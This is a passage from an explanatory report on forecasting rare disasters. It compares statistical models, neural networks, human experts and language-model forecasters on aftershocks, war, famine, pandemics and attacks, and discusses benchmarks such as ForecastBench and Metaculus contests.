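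The standard model is the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence model (ETAS), which agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted. It treats every earthquake as a possible cause of others:

rate now = background rate + sum over past earthquakes of (effect of size × decay with time)

Suppose an area normally has 0.2 earthquakes a day above a certain size. A magnitude 6 earthquake yesterday might add 30 a day, and a magnitude 5 ten days ago might add 0.3, because it was smaller and most of its effect has worn off. The forecast is then 30.5 a day. After decades of observation, seismologists chose the formulas for how the effect grows with magnitude and fades with time, and a computer fits the numbers in those formulas to local data.

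Neural networks can learn these effects from the data without anyone choosing their shape. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) compared five such models with ETAS on Californian earthquakes, and none did better overall. Earlier papers had reported good results for all five on earthquakes, but had never compared them with ETAS. One widely used test had left out the period around Japan's magnitude 9.0 earthquake in 2011 as an outlier, although governments most need forecasts after earthquakes like that. It also alternated training periods with test periods, so a model could learn from what happened just after the events it had to forecast.

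Stockman and colleagues also used ETAS and two of the neural models to simulate the next 24 hours 10,000 times each day, and checked whether the real number of earthquakes was plausible given the simulations. The other three neural models were too slow for this test. A perfect model would pass on about 95% of days. Across California, ETAS passed on 95.8% and the two neural models on 86–87%. In a dataset for southern California, ETAS passed on 92.6% and the neural models on 70% and 27%.

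The neural models did best in quiet periods and worst after large earthquakes. One likely reason is that, unlike ETAS, they did not use the magnitudes of past earthquakes. Some also used only the last 20 events, so a major earthquake could drop out of their input within hours. In the simulations, even ETAS had trouble with the busiest days.

Two newer models do better. In *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fed the output of ETAS into a neural network and tested it on a 2016–2017 series of earthquakes in central Italy. The combined model predicted the timing of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or above better than ETAS or a neural network alone, provided it could also learn from smaller ones. Its advantage was modest, and in the settings that suited it, it gave 55–58% of the earthquakes a higher likelihood than ETAS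 did. It was no better at predicting their magnitude, which matters more to somebody deciding whether to let people back into damaged buildings.

*Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhu, 2026) describes QuakeGen, a model trained on 2,046 earthquake sequences from around the world. QuakeGen uses the same technique as many image generators, starting with random noise and gradually turning it into a map of where aftershocks may occur. It produces 100 maps for each forecast, and averaging them gives the expected number of aftershocks in each place.

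Zhu tested QuakeGen on 80 earthquakes from 2024 and 2025, using the first 1.6 hours of aftershocks. QuakeGen predicted the locations of later aftershocks better than the model the US Geological Survey uses. After the magnitude 7.5 earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula, for example, aftershocks spread along a line about 150 km long. QuakeGen reproduced this line, whereas the Survey's model predicted a circle. In southern California, QuakeGen did about as well as versions of ETAS tuned to each area.

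These results are promising, but Zhu built the model after the test earthquakes had happened, so a trial in real time would be stronger evidence. QuakeGen also predicted too few aftershocks for the largest earthquake in the test, a magnitude 8.8 off Kamchatka, Russia. Although millions of earthquakes have been recorded, there are few that large to learn from.

Earlier research on aftershocks gives reason for caution. In 2018, researchers reported that a deep neural network could predict aftershock locations better than a standard measure of stress in the rock. The following year, other researchers matched its accuracy with a model that had two adjustable numbers.

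An agency could let any of these models issue aftershock forecasts automatically, since ETAS already replaces case-by-case judgement with a formula. But seismologists' knowledge is still necessary, even with the successful newer models. Xiong and colleagues got their improvement by building it back into the network.

### War and the "no change" forecast

Most countries are at peace in most months, and most wars last longer than a month, so a forecast that nothing will change is hard to beat.

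Suppose 10 of 100 countries are at war this year. Next year, nine of them are still at war, one has made peace, and a new war has begun in another country. A forecaster who repeats this year's list is right about 98 countries. But a government that wants to evacuate its citizens or send mediators needs to know about the new war, which the forecaster missed.

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), uses machine learning to forecast deaths in armed conflict. Its organisers have twice invited other teams to compete on the same task. In the first competition, teams predicted changes in the number of conflict deaths in Africa. Most models did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change, as Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*. Even sophisticated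 models tended to miss conflicts that broke out in places that had been peaceful.

For the second competition, Hegre and colleagues asked for a range of possible death tolls with probabilities, because a single figure can hide a small chance of many deaths. An average forecast of one death could mean that one person will almost certainly die, or that there is a 1% chance of a massacre of 100, and a government would prepare very differently for the two.

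Teams had to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025. The organisers also added very simple benchmarks, which they called "conflictology". For a country, the benchmark treats each of the past 12 monthly death tolls as equally likely to occur again. If nobody died in 11 of those months and 60 people died in the other, it forecasts a 1 in 12 chance of 60 deaths. It cannot predict the start of a war in a country that has had a peaceful year. Yet according to PRIO, it led the rankings for both countries and smaller areas in February 2025.

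Machine learning has done better in other tests. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the competing entries, which covers Africa and the Middle East in squares about 55 km wide. The entry first estimates whether anybody will die in a square in a given month, and then how many. In the paper's evaluation, it beat benchmarks based on past conflict almost every time, up to a year ahead.

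The margins were tiny, partly because fewer than 0.4% of the squares had any deaths in an average month, so every forecast scored well for predicting peace. Mittermaier and colleagues used simulated forecasts to show that such small differences can reflect real improvements. Their models did clearly better than the benchmarks in countries and years with some violence, and worse in peaceful ones. They write that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will start.

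More data about a country's politics and economy may not help much in predicting when violence will start, because these conditions change slowly while violence can start within days. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) tested HydraNet, a neural network that used only the pattern of past violence. HydraNet ranked dangerous places better than a 2020 version of VIEWS that also used political and economic data. Both beat a forecast of no change on most measures, but that forecast remained competitive on the Brier score.

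Some false alarms may still be useful. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a model that missed the spread of fighting in Mali and along the border between Sudan and South Sudan. The model also kept predicting violence in north-eastern Nigeria after the violence had declined. The armed group Boko Haram had retreated there in 2015, but the paper argues that the long-term danger remained. An aid agency might therefore have been right to keep supplies nearby.

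PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. These results are hard to judge without knowing how many countries the previous year's list would have got right. The system forecast 4,300 deaths in Sudan for 2026, more than twice its forecast of a month earlier but well below the roughly 7,200 already recorded in 2025. PRIO says the system's forecasts tend to be conservative.

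These competitions mostly compared models with formulas, not with diplomats or intelligence analysts. They show that a government shouldn't rely on today's conflict models to warn it of a new war, but they don't show that its analysts would do better. A ministry could test this by asking its analysts every month for the probability of a new conflict in each country and comparing their accuracy with the model's on those forecasts alone.

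### Famine

Famine usually develops over months, as harvests fail, prices rise and families sell what they own, so analysts have time to forecast it. Analysts at the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government set up in 1985, make assumptions about rain, prices, fighting and aid, work out how each would affect what households can buy or grow, and place each area on a five-phase scale from minimal problems to famine.

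As with war, most areas stay in the same phase from one assessment to the next, so a high overall success rate is weak evidence of forecasting skill. It is more useful to compare forecasts for areas that get worse. *Predicting Food Crises* (Andrée and colleagues, 2020), a World Bank study, tested a statistical model on new food crises. The model's forecasts compared favourably with experts' outlooks, particularly further ahead. This supports using models to give earlier warning, at least for the kinds of crisis that have happened many times before.

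Famine itself is much rarer. International experts have confirmed only a few since 2010, including in Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017, Sudan in 2024 and Gaza in 2025. War or restrictions on aid played a large part in all of them, so a model trained mainly on droughts might have missed them.

A correct warning can also look wrong afterwards if people act on it. If analysts forecast a famine, donors send food and the famine doesn't happen, a model trained on the record may learn to treat the warning signs as harmless. This is the selective labels problem again, because aid decisions, like judges' decisions, affect which outcomes can be observed. FEWS NET partly deals with this by marking areas on its maps that would probably be at least one phase worse without aid. Analysts have to judge which areas those are, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the food.

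### Pandemics

Since 1900 the world has had influenza pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and the Covid-19 pandemic from 2020. For five events in 126 years, Rougier's formula gives a 19% chance of another within five years.

But the UK register assesses a catastrophic pandemic, and the 2009 pandemic was fairly mild. If officials count only 1918 and Covid-19, the chance falls to 9%. If they count all the pandemics but start in 1950, because air travel and modern medicine make earlier decades a poor guide, it rises to 25%. They would also have to decide whether to include HIV, which has killed tens of millions of people but spread slowly.

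The first two of these estimates fall within the register's 5–25% band for a future pandemic, and the third is on its upper edge, so the official rating is reasonable. It is also very uncertain, because two events in 126 years give a 95% interval of about 1% to 25% for the five-year chance, even assuming constant conditions.

The conditions that affect pandemic risk change over time, and some changes raise the risk while others lower it. People travel more and keep more animals close together, which helps new diseases spread. Laboratories can identify a virus and design a vaccine much faster than in 1968, but a laboratory accident could also start an outbreak. A model can't learn the size of these effects from five pandemics. Biologists understand the mechanisms better, but they also have too few past pandemics to check their estimates against.

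Models have much more data once a disease is spreading, because new cases are reported every day. During the Covid-19 pandemic, research teams in the United States submitted weekly forecasts to a shared database. The combined forecasts were more reliable than those of most individual models, but accuracy fell quickly beyond a few weeks, and models often missed when cases would begin to rise or fall. People changed their behaviour in response to the outbreak and to the forecasts. A health department could therefore use a model to plan next week's hospital beds without relying on it to predict whether a pandemic will start this decade.

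### Attackers who adapt

Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist may react to a forecast. Suppose a city has one security team and two railway stations. A successful attack would do 90 units of harm at the central station and 60 at the northern one, and the team stops any attack where it is on duty. All past attacks were at the central station, so a model trained on them predicts that the next one will be there too. If the team therefore guards the central station every day, an attacker who notices this will go to the northern station and do 60 units of harm.

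Suppose the city chooses where to send the team at random each morning, with a 60% chance of picking the central station. An attack then does 36 units of harm on average at either station (0.4 × 90 at the central one, 0.6 × 60 at the other), so the attacker gains nothing by switching. This reasoning comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions by people who respond to one another. Los Angeles airport has used it to plan vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. It assumes that attackers know the odds and choose sensibly, but many don't.

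Attack records can also omit plots that the police stopped. If police stop nine plots out of ten, a model trained only on completed attacks learns from just a tenth of the plots. A decade without attacks might mean that nobody wanted to attack or that the police stopped those who tried. These explanations have opposite implications for whether a government should cut the police budget.

Where attacks are common, models can still find patterns. One attack often makes others more likely for a while, and researchers have applied models similar to ETAS to attacks in Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand. A national risk assessment usually concerns rarer events. Rougier counted about 11 vehicle-ramming attacks by terrorists in western Europe over nine years, which gives a 70% chance of at least one the next year. He guessed that a third of such attacks happen in Britain, which gives a 33% chance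 there. He also considered a quarter and a half, which would have given 26% and 45%.

Intelligence may be far more useful than such a count. An analyst who learns that a group has hired a lorry knows something decisive that isn't in any database, like the researcher who learned of the professor's broken leg. Attacks are therefore the strongest case for letting experts depart from a calculated rate, but they are also the hardest case for outsiders to check, since both the intelligence and the probability are often secret. An agency could at least record its analysts' probabilities and score them internally.

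### Asking experts systematically

Governments don't have to rely on whichever expert speaks most confidently. Structured expert judgement is a formal way to collect experts' probabilities and combine them. In the best-known version, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed, experts first have to show how well they judge their own uncertainty:

1. The organisers write about ten or more test questions from the experts' field. They know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.
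2. For each question, every expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true answer should fall below the low figure 5% of the time, below the middle one half of the time and above the high one 5% of the time.
3. The organisers score each expert's calibration by comparing how often the answers fell into each of the four ranges with the expected 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
4. They also score how informative each expert is. Narrow ranges earn more than wide ones.
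5. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight. Anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off gets no weight.
6. The experts then answer the questions the government cares about, and the organisers take a weighted average.

The calibration score is a probability. If s is the share of answers that fell into each range, p is the expected share and N is the number of questions, the organisers calculate:

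D = 2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)

They then use a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to work out how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to get a D at least this large by chance.

Suppose two volcanologists, Farah and George, each answer ten test questions. For Farah, one correct answer falls below her low figure, four fall in each of her two middle ranges and one falls above her high figure. Her D is 0.9 and her calibration score is 0.83. George gives much narrower ranges, and six of the ten correct answers fall outside them, three below and three above. His D is 15 and his calibration score is about 0.002. Even if his answers are nearly twice as informative as hers, Farah gets more than 99% of the weight.

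If Farah then gives an eruption a 2% chance over five years and George gives it 20%, the weighted estimate is about 2%, while a simple average is 11%. The choice of method alone can move a hazard into a different likelihood band.

Volcanologists have used the method on the Caribbean island of Montserrat since its volcano became active in 1995. Cooke and his colleagues have reviewed dozens of studies from several fields and found that many individual experts were badly overconfident, and that performance weights usually gave better results than equal weights. Critics pointed out that the early reviews used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. When researchers held some questions back for testing, the advantage shrank but mostly remained.

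This is good evidence that testing experts is worthwhile, but the tests use questions whose answers can be checked. Someone can be good at estimating how much ash a volcano will produce next month and still be wrong about the chance of a once-in-1,000-years eruption. An agency could also give the test questions to a statistical model and weight its answers like those of any other panel member. That would be a fairer way to choose between the model and the experts than arguing about whether machines or people have better judgement in general.

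### A tournament on extreme risks

Experts in a subject may not be the best people to forecast it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence. Some were experts on these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. Participants earned rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

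By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both groups did much better than educated members of the public. Both underestimated progress in artificial intelligence and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

The result suggests that a government could use either group for questions about the next few years. But equal accuracy over three years doesn't show which group is closer to the truth about the largest risks. In 2022 the typical expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 6%, and the typical superforecaster put it at about 1%. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

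### What experts know that isn't in the record

Officials are sometimes right to put a hazard in the lowest likelihood bands without 7,500 years of records. Suppose a chemical plant can explode only if a valve sticks, an alarm fails and an operator makes a mistake, all in the same year. Engineers have tested thousands of valves and alarms, and put the yearly chances of the three failures at 1 in 100, 1 in 50 and 1 in 20. If the failures are independent, the chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year. The engineers can estimate this even though the plant has never exploded, because each of the three failures happens often enough to measure.

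The calculation's accuracy depends on how well they understand the plant. If a flood that happens once in 1,000 years would cause all three failures at once, the chance of an explosion is about 100 times higher than they thought. A good engineer may notice that the valve and the alarm are in the same basement, but a model trained on separate records of valves and alarms has no data about that basement.

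Experts can also rule out some outcomes. Zhu uses a standard relationship between an earthquake's magnitude and the length of fault that breaks, which gives about 40 km for magnitude 7, 200 km for magnitude 8 and nearly 1,000 km for magnitude 9. A seismologist who knows that a fault is 40 km long and isolated can therefore rule out a magnitude 9 earthquake on it, even if the record of past earthquakes is short. But experts can set these limits too low. Rougier notes that the 2011 earthquake in Japan and its tsunami, and the 2016 Kaikōura earthquake in New Zealand, were much larger than expected.

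Causal knowledge is most valuable when conditions have just changed. If a regulator closes the most dangerous plants after an accident, an expert can lower her estimate of the risk the same day, while a rate calculated from past accidents rises because it now includes the new one. She may also overreact to a vivid event or trust a neat explanation too much, so it makes sense for her to start from the calculated rate and explain any adjustment. A government can't test whether a single adjustment was right, but it can check her reasoning about common events, such as how often alarms fail.

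The table compares the hazards on these points. A "best" result is the one best supported by the evidence above, which is thin for some hazards.

| Hazard | Events to learn from | Best machine result | Best human method | What nobody can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aftershocks | Thousands after one large earthquake | Zhu's model matches tuned versions of ETAS, and Xiong and colleagues' beats ETAS on timing in some settings | Seismologists' knowledge, which they have built into ETAS | Little, except after the very largest earthquakes |
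| First large earthquake on a fault | Often none or one in written records | A rate extrapolated from smaller earthquakes | Geological evidence and physical limits, combined by structured judgement | Whether the yearly chance on one fault is 0.5% or 2% |
| War | Many months of continuing wars, few new ones | Small gains over forecasts based on past violence | Regional analysts, if their ministry scores them | The chance of war in a country long at peace |
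| Famine | Many food crises, few confirmed famines | A statistical model that compares well with experts on new food crises | FEWS NET's scenarios | What would have happened without aid |
| Pandemic | About five since 1900 | A five-year chance of 9–25%, depending on which events and years count | Structured judgement that starts from this count | The chance of a pandemic from an unknown pathogen |
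| Terrorist attack | Many small attacks, few or none of the worst kinds | Short-term patterns where attacks are common | Intelligence on intent and capability | Whether a quiet period is due to good policing or a lack of attackers |

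## AI forecasters built on language models

An AI forecaster can estimate the risk of an event with hardly any precedents, because it works from reports and news. In 2026 the best of these systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolved within a few months. That record is weak evidence of their accuracy on rare disasters, because it takes hundreds of resolved questions to tell a 3% risk from a 1% risk. If every department used the same few models, a government could make the same mistake in many estimates at once.

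### From question to probability

Most AI forecasters put an ordinary language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process, as Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). Suppose an official wants to know the chance that a cholera outbreak in a neighbouring country will cause at least 100 cases in her own within six months. A typical system might work like this:

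1. **Split the question.** A model breaks it into smaller ones, such as whether the outbreak is growing, how many people cross the border and whether the border towns have clean water.
2. **Search.** The program looks for news, health bulletins and statistics on each.
3. **Filter.** A model discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
4. **Find a base rate.** If 4 of 20 similar outbreaks spread this far, the starting point is 20%.
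5. **Forecast.** Several models read the material, write out their reasoning and give probabilities, say 15%, 22% and 35%.
6. **Combine.** The program takes the middle figure, 22%, or another model reads all the reasoning and settles on a number.

Simpler systems can also do fairly well. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs bots that search the internet and then give a model a prompt of about 30 lines, reproduced in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). The prompt includes questions about how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the event might or might not come about. It also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, which is good advice for most questions but not for spotting a new war. Each bot runs the prompt five times and combines the answers.

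These systems can read far more than a person can. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, says that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system interpreted Ethiopian election results published in Amharic. The newsletter also says that the systems can't open some web pages, sometimes apply probability wrongly, and can be too confident in their reasoning.

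Reading more doesn't give a forecasting system more past events to learn from. When it forecasts the next pandemic, it has the same few past cases as everyone else, though like a human expert it can also read about laboratory accidents, near misses and changes in farming. It therefore has roughly the same advantages over a formula as an expert has, and a government has the same difficulty checking its answers as it has checking an expert's.

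### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament on extreme risks, also runs ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of AI systems with people. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, explain that all the questions concern the future, so no model can have seen the answers in training. There are two types:

- **Dataset questions**, which a program generates from regularly updated statistics. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%.
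- **Market questions**, which come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

In the first comparison in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model. The leading models did about as well as members of the public with little or no forecasting experience.

Two years later the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for a system from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate.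 A high p-value means the test found no clear difference, but it doesn't show that there is none.

AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above them on early results for these questions. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. The institute considers the market result more significant because market questions often require judgement about one-off events, while forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up a lot of figures.

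On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reported that the questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system, yet it beat four start-ups that had raised a combined total of more than $15 million. Luck may have helped him, but the result suggests that much of the system's accuracy came from the underlying language models, in which case a government department could build a competent forecaster cheaply.

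The Cup is weaker evidence about human ability, because its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. It also rewards entrants who stay close to the right answer for longest, which favours a program that can update every forecast each night, as most people don't have time to do. This advantage doesn't require better judgement, though it would be useful to a government that has to monitor 95 risks.

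### Is the human baseline out of date?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that ForecastBench compares the latest models with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although research has found that teams outperform individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the facts are not in dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier comparison, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, says that the superforecasters and the latest models had no questions in common.

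The institute still compares them by adjusting each score for the difficulty of the question. For market questions, it measures difficulty by how wrong the market was. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that on the 57 market questions from the human round that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so they beat it by 0.017. A system that answers other questions in 2026 earns a similar adjusted score if it beats the market by the same amount. This is fair only if the market is as hard to beat in 2026 as it was in 2024. If AI traders have made prices more accurate since then, the adjustment underrates the machines. The 57 questions are also a small sample for the human score.

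Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that developers get many attempts, so one system may eventually beat the human score by luck.

A better test gives people and machines the same questions at the same time. Metaculus has done this since 2024 with a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, and a team of the best bots. In spring 2026 ten Pros and ten bots answered 99 questions. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, which reduces the role of luck. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, so the complaint about forecasters working alone doesn't apply here.

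The bots' score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability), using the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. Zero means they did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages:

| Season | Bots' score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
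| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave 41% to something that the Pros gave 50%, and −0.26 if they gave it 49.9%. The summer gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In July 2026 Good Judgment could still point out that the Pros had won every contest by a large margin, but Metaculus has since published the spring and summer results, which don't support that argument. Four of the ten individual Pros still beat every bot in the summer.

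The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline. It had published no results by early December.

### Are the machines copying the market?

ForecastBench shows entrants a recent market price with each market question, so a system can look skilful by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

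Dominus calculated how much the price improves forecasts. The table uses ForecastBench's scale, on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one that always says 50% scores 50.

| Forecast on market questions | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
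| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Most entrants would have been more accurate if they had copied the market price. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than it, and none was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The correction is needed because a few of 527 entrants will always look good by chance. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both would pass a significance test without the correction. Other people had singled out these two before Dominus tested them, so luck is a less likely explanation for their results.

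Copying therefore explains much of the typical system's score but probably not all of Cassi's. It also can't explain why Cassi's system did as well as the superforecasters, because they saw the prices too. One superforecaster wrote that the market's 36% was "about right".

Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market in forecasting the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to its own explanations, the system relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, according to Good Judgment. But traders watch the Federal Reserve closely, so there may be little for a machine to add.

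The 51.5 that ForecastBench's own models scored without the market price matters more to governments, because most risks in a national register have no active betting market and so no price for a system to start from. That score understates how well the best systems can forecast, since these baseline models lacked the search tools that other systems use. Metaculus's contests are more encouraging because Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, though the bots may still find prices for similar questions elsewhere. A department that wants to buy forecasts should ask how accurate the supplier's system is on questions with no market.

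### Ranges, conditions and distant dates

ForecastBench has scored only yes-or-no questions, but governments often need to know how large an event might be. Suppose two systems both give a 50% chance that an epidemic will cause more than 1,000 cases, but the first gives a 10% chance of more than 3,000 and the second a 10% chance of more than 20,000. They would get the same score on a yes-or-no question about 1,000 cases, but a health department would plan for far more hospital beds if it believed the second.

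More capable models may even do worse at setting the upper end of a forecast range. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested forecasts of quantities that grow quickly and then change course, including measles cases over 35 pre-vaccine seasons. More capable models were better at detecting growth, so they raised the top of their ranges. This improved the forecasts when growth continued but worsened them in the more common cases when it didn't. Scoring the forecasts on a single yes-or-no threshold would not have revealed the problem.

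This objection applies only partly to Metaculus's contests, where 27 of the 99 questions in spring asked for a number and 9 were multiple choice. The Forecasting Research Institute also planned to add questions about ranges to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

Officials also want to know what will happen if they act. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. Alexander reported on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in November 2026 that the institute had tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to were working on a new test. They expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

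Even a good conditional forecast can mislead an official who wants to know the effect of a decision. Suppose an agency usually evacuates towns only before the worst floods. A forecaster could then correctly say that more people are likely to die if the agency orders an evacuation than if it doesn't, even though evacuating saves lives. The agency needs a causal forecast, which compares the same flood with and without an evacuation. Nobody can observe both, so the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. This may show whether a system can tell conditional questions from causal ones, but an evacuation involves many things that the game doesn't.

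Long-range forecasts are also mostly untested. The Metaculus Cup runs for about four months. ForecastBench includes questions that look up to ten years ahead, but the first three-year forecasts from the 2024 human round can't be scored until July 2027. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic, quoted in the Hindustan Times, thinks people are still better than AI at forecasting years ahead, but says good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test.

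### Telling 3% from 1%

An AI forecaster will give a probability for almost anything. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes a livestream about Autocast, a Metaculus tool that takes any question. He and his guest asked about a war between the United States and China, and about whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. A user can easily get a precise answer to the second question, but checking its accuracy is almost impossible.

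Even for smaller disasters, it takes many cases to tell which of two systems forecasts better. Suppose systems H and J forecast a long series of independent events, with H always giving a probability of 3% and J always giving 1%. Each event that happens triples the odds that H is right rather than J, because H gave it three times the probability. Each event that doesn't happen multiplies those odds by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, so it takes about 54 non-events to offset one disaster.

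If p is the correct probability and q is the wrong one, the average number of questions it takes to favour the better system by 20 to 1 is about:

N = ln(20) / [p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

This gives about 230 questions if 3% is right and about 325 if 1% is right. Even if H and J disagreed in this way about all 95 risks in the UK's register, and every forecast covered five years, getting 230 answers would take about 12 years. It would probably take longer, because the risks are not independent. A single war could cause a cyber attack, a fuel shortage and a wave of refugees, and together these would provide much less evidence than three independent events.

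Such differences barely affect a leaderboard based on Brier scores. If the true chance of an event is 3%, a forecast of 1% adds an average of only 0.02² = 0.0004 to the score. A forecast of 70% when the true chance is 60% adds 0.01, 25 times as much. By comparison, the superforecasters' lead over the best models was 0.017 in the institute's earlier comparison. A system could therefore come first on ForecastBench while putting every catastrophe at a third of its real probability.

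Benchmarks contain many unlikely events. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. An agency could usefully test whether a system is generally too confident by collecting all the questions to which it gave less than 5% and counting how often the event happened. But many ordinary events, such as a minister resigning by Friday, are unlikely only because little time is left for them to happen. Estimating the chance of a new pathogen requires knowledge of biology and laboratories, so a system could be bad at it despite being good at questions with short deadlines.

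Forecasting methods can also fail when a trend speeds up. Alexander says that both people and machines have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026, for example, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving, by the end of the year, one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Some experts reply that 5% events sometimes happen, and that many misses about AI may be one mistake because the questions are related. Even so, a government facing a new kind of threat has reason to worry about a mistake that affects every related forecast.

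Testing the systems on past disasters is also difficult, because a model's training data may reveal what happened. The training data of a model built in 2026 includes Covid-19, so even if developers gave the model only news from before 2020, its "forecast" of a pandemic that year would not show that it can predict one. Only events that happened after a model was trained provide a reliable test, and few of those are disasters.

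An agency can still check whether a system's answers are consistent with one another. For example, a flood that breaches the defences in three places can't be more likely than a flood that breaches them in at least one. The system's yearly and five-year figures for the same risk should also be compatible. An agency can easily ask 100 versions of a question, and contradictory answers would show that at least some of them are wrong, though consistent answers could still all be too low.

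### Learning from experts instead of events

When there are too few disasters to learn from, researchers can also train a model on experts' estimates. In *Subjective Machines* (2022), Brito and colleagues did this for robotic submarines, which explore places such as the sea under Antarctic ice. Experts had read descriptions of faults and estimated the chance that each fault would lead to the loss of the vehicle in open water, near the coast, under sea ice or under an ice shelf. The researchers sorted the experts into optimists and pessimists, which gave them 800 combined estimates for 100 faults.

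Researchers used a language model to turn each fault description into numbers, added facts such as the environment and the type of submarine, and trained a second model to predict the experts' estimates. In one fault, water got into the GPS antenna and the submarine surfaced 700 metres from where it should have been. The table compares the experts' estimates for this fault with those of a model trained without it.

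| | Experts | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Open water, optimists | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Open water, pessimists | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Ice shelf, optimists | 10.5% | 6.5% |
| Ice shelf, pessimists | 22.2% | 19.2% |

These answers are close, but the typical error across all the faults was larger. Most versions of the forecasting model that used the best language model and the other facts had errors of about 10 to 17 percentage points, too large to distinguish small risks. The descriptions were almost useless without the other facts. These language models are much weaker than today's, so a new version might do better.

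Even a perfect imitation would have been only as good as the experts' shared beliefs. Data from real missions with another submarine later showed that the pessimists had been more accurate than the optimists, so a model that copied the optimists perfectly would have been less useful than one that copied the pessimists. Consistency helped Dawes's models outperform the experts they copied, but it can't correct a mistake that all the experts make.

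Today's AI forecasters may copy expert judgement without anyone intending it. A system that searches the web to estimate the chance of a pandemic in Britain may find the 5–25% given in the government's risk register and answer within that range. If officials then treat the answer as independent support for their estimate, they are counting their own opinion twice. They could block the register from the system's searches, but it may already be in the model's training data.

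### What governments are doing, and what they could do

Governments have begun to buy these forecasts, though few details are public. The Hürriyet Daily News reports that Mantic has worked for the British government, but doesn't name the department or the task. Without published scores, outsiders can't tell whether the forecasts were better than those officials would have produced.

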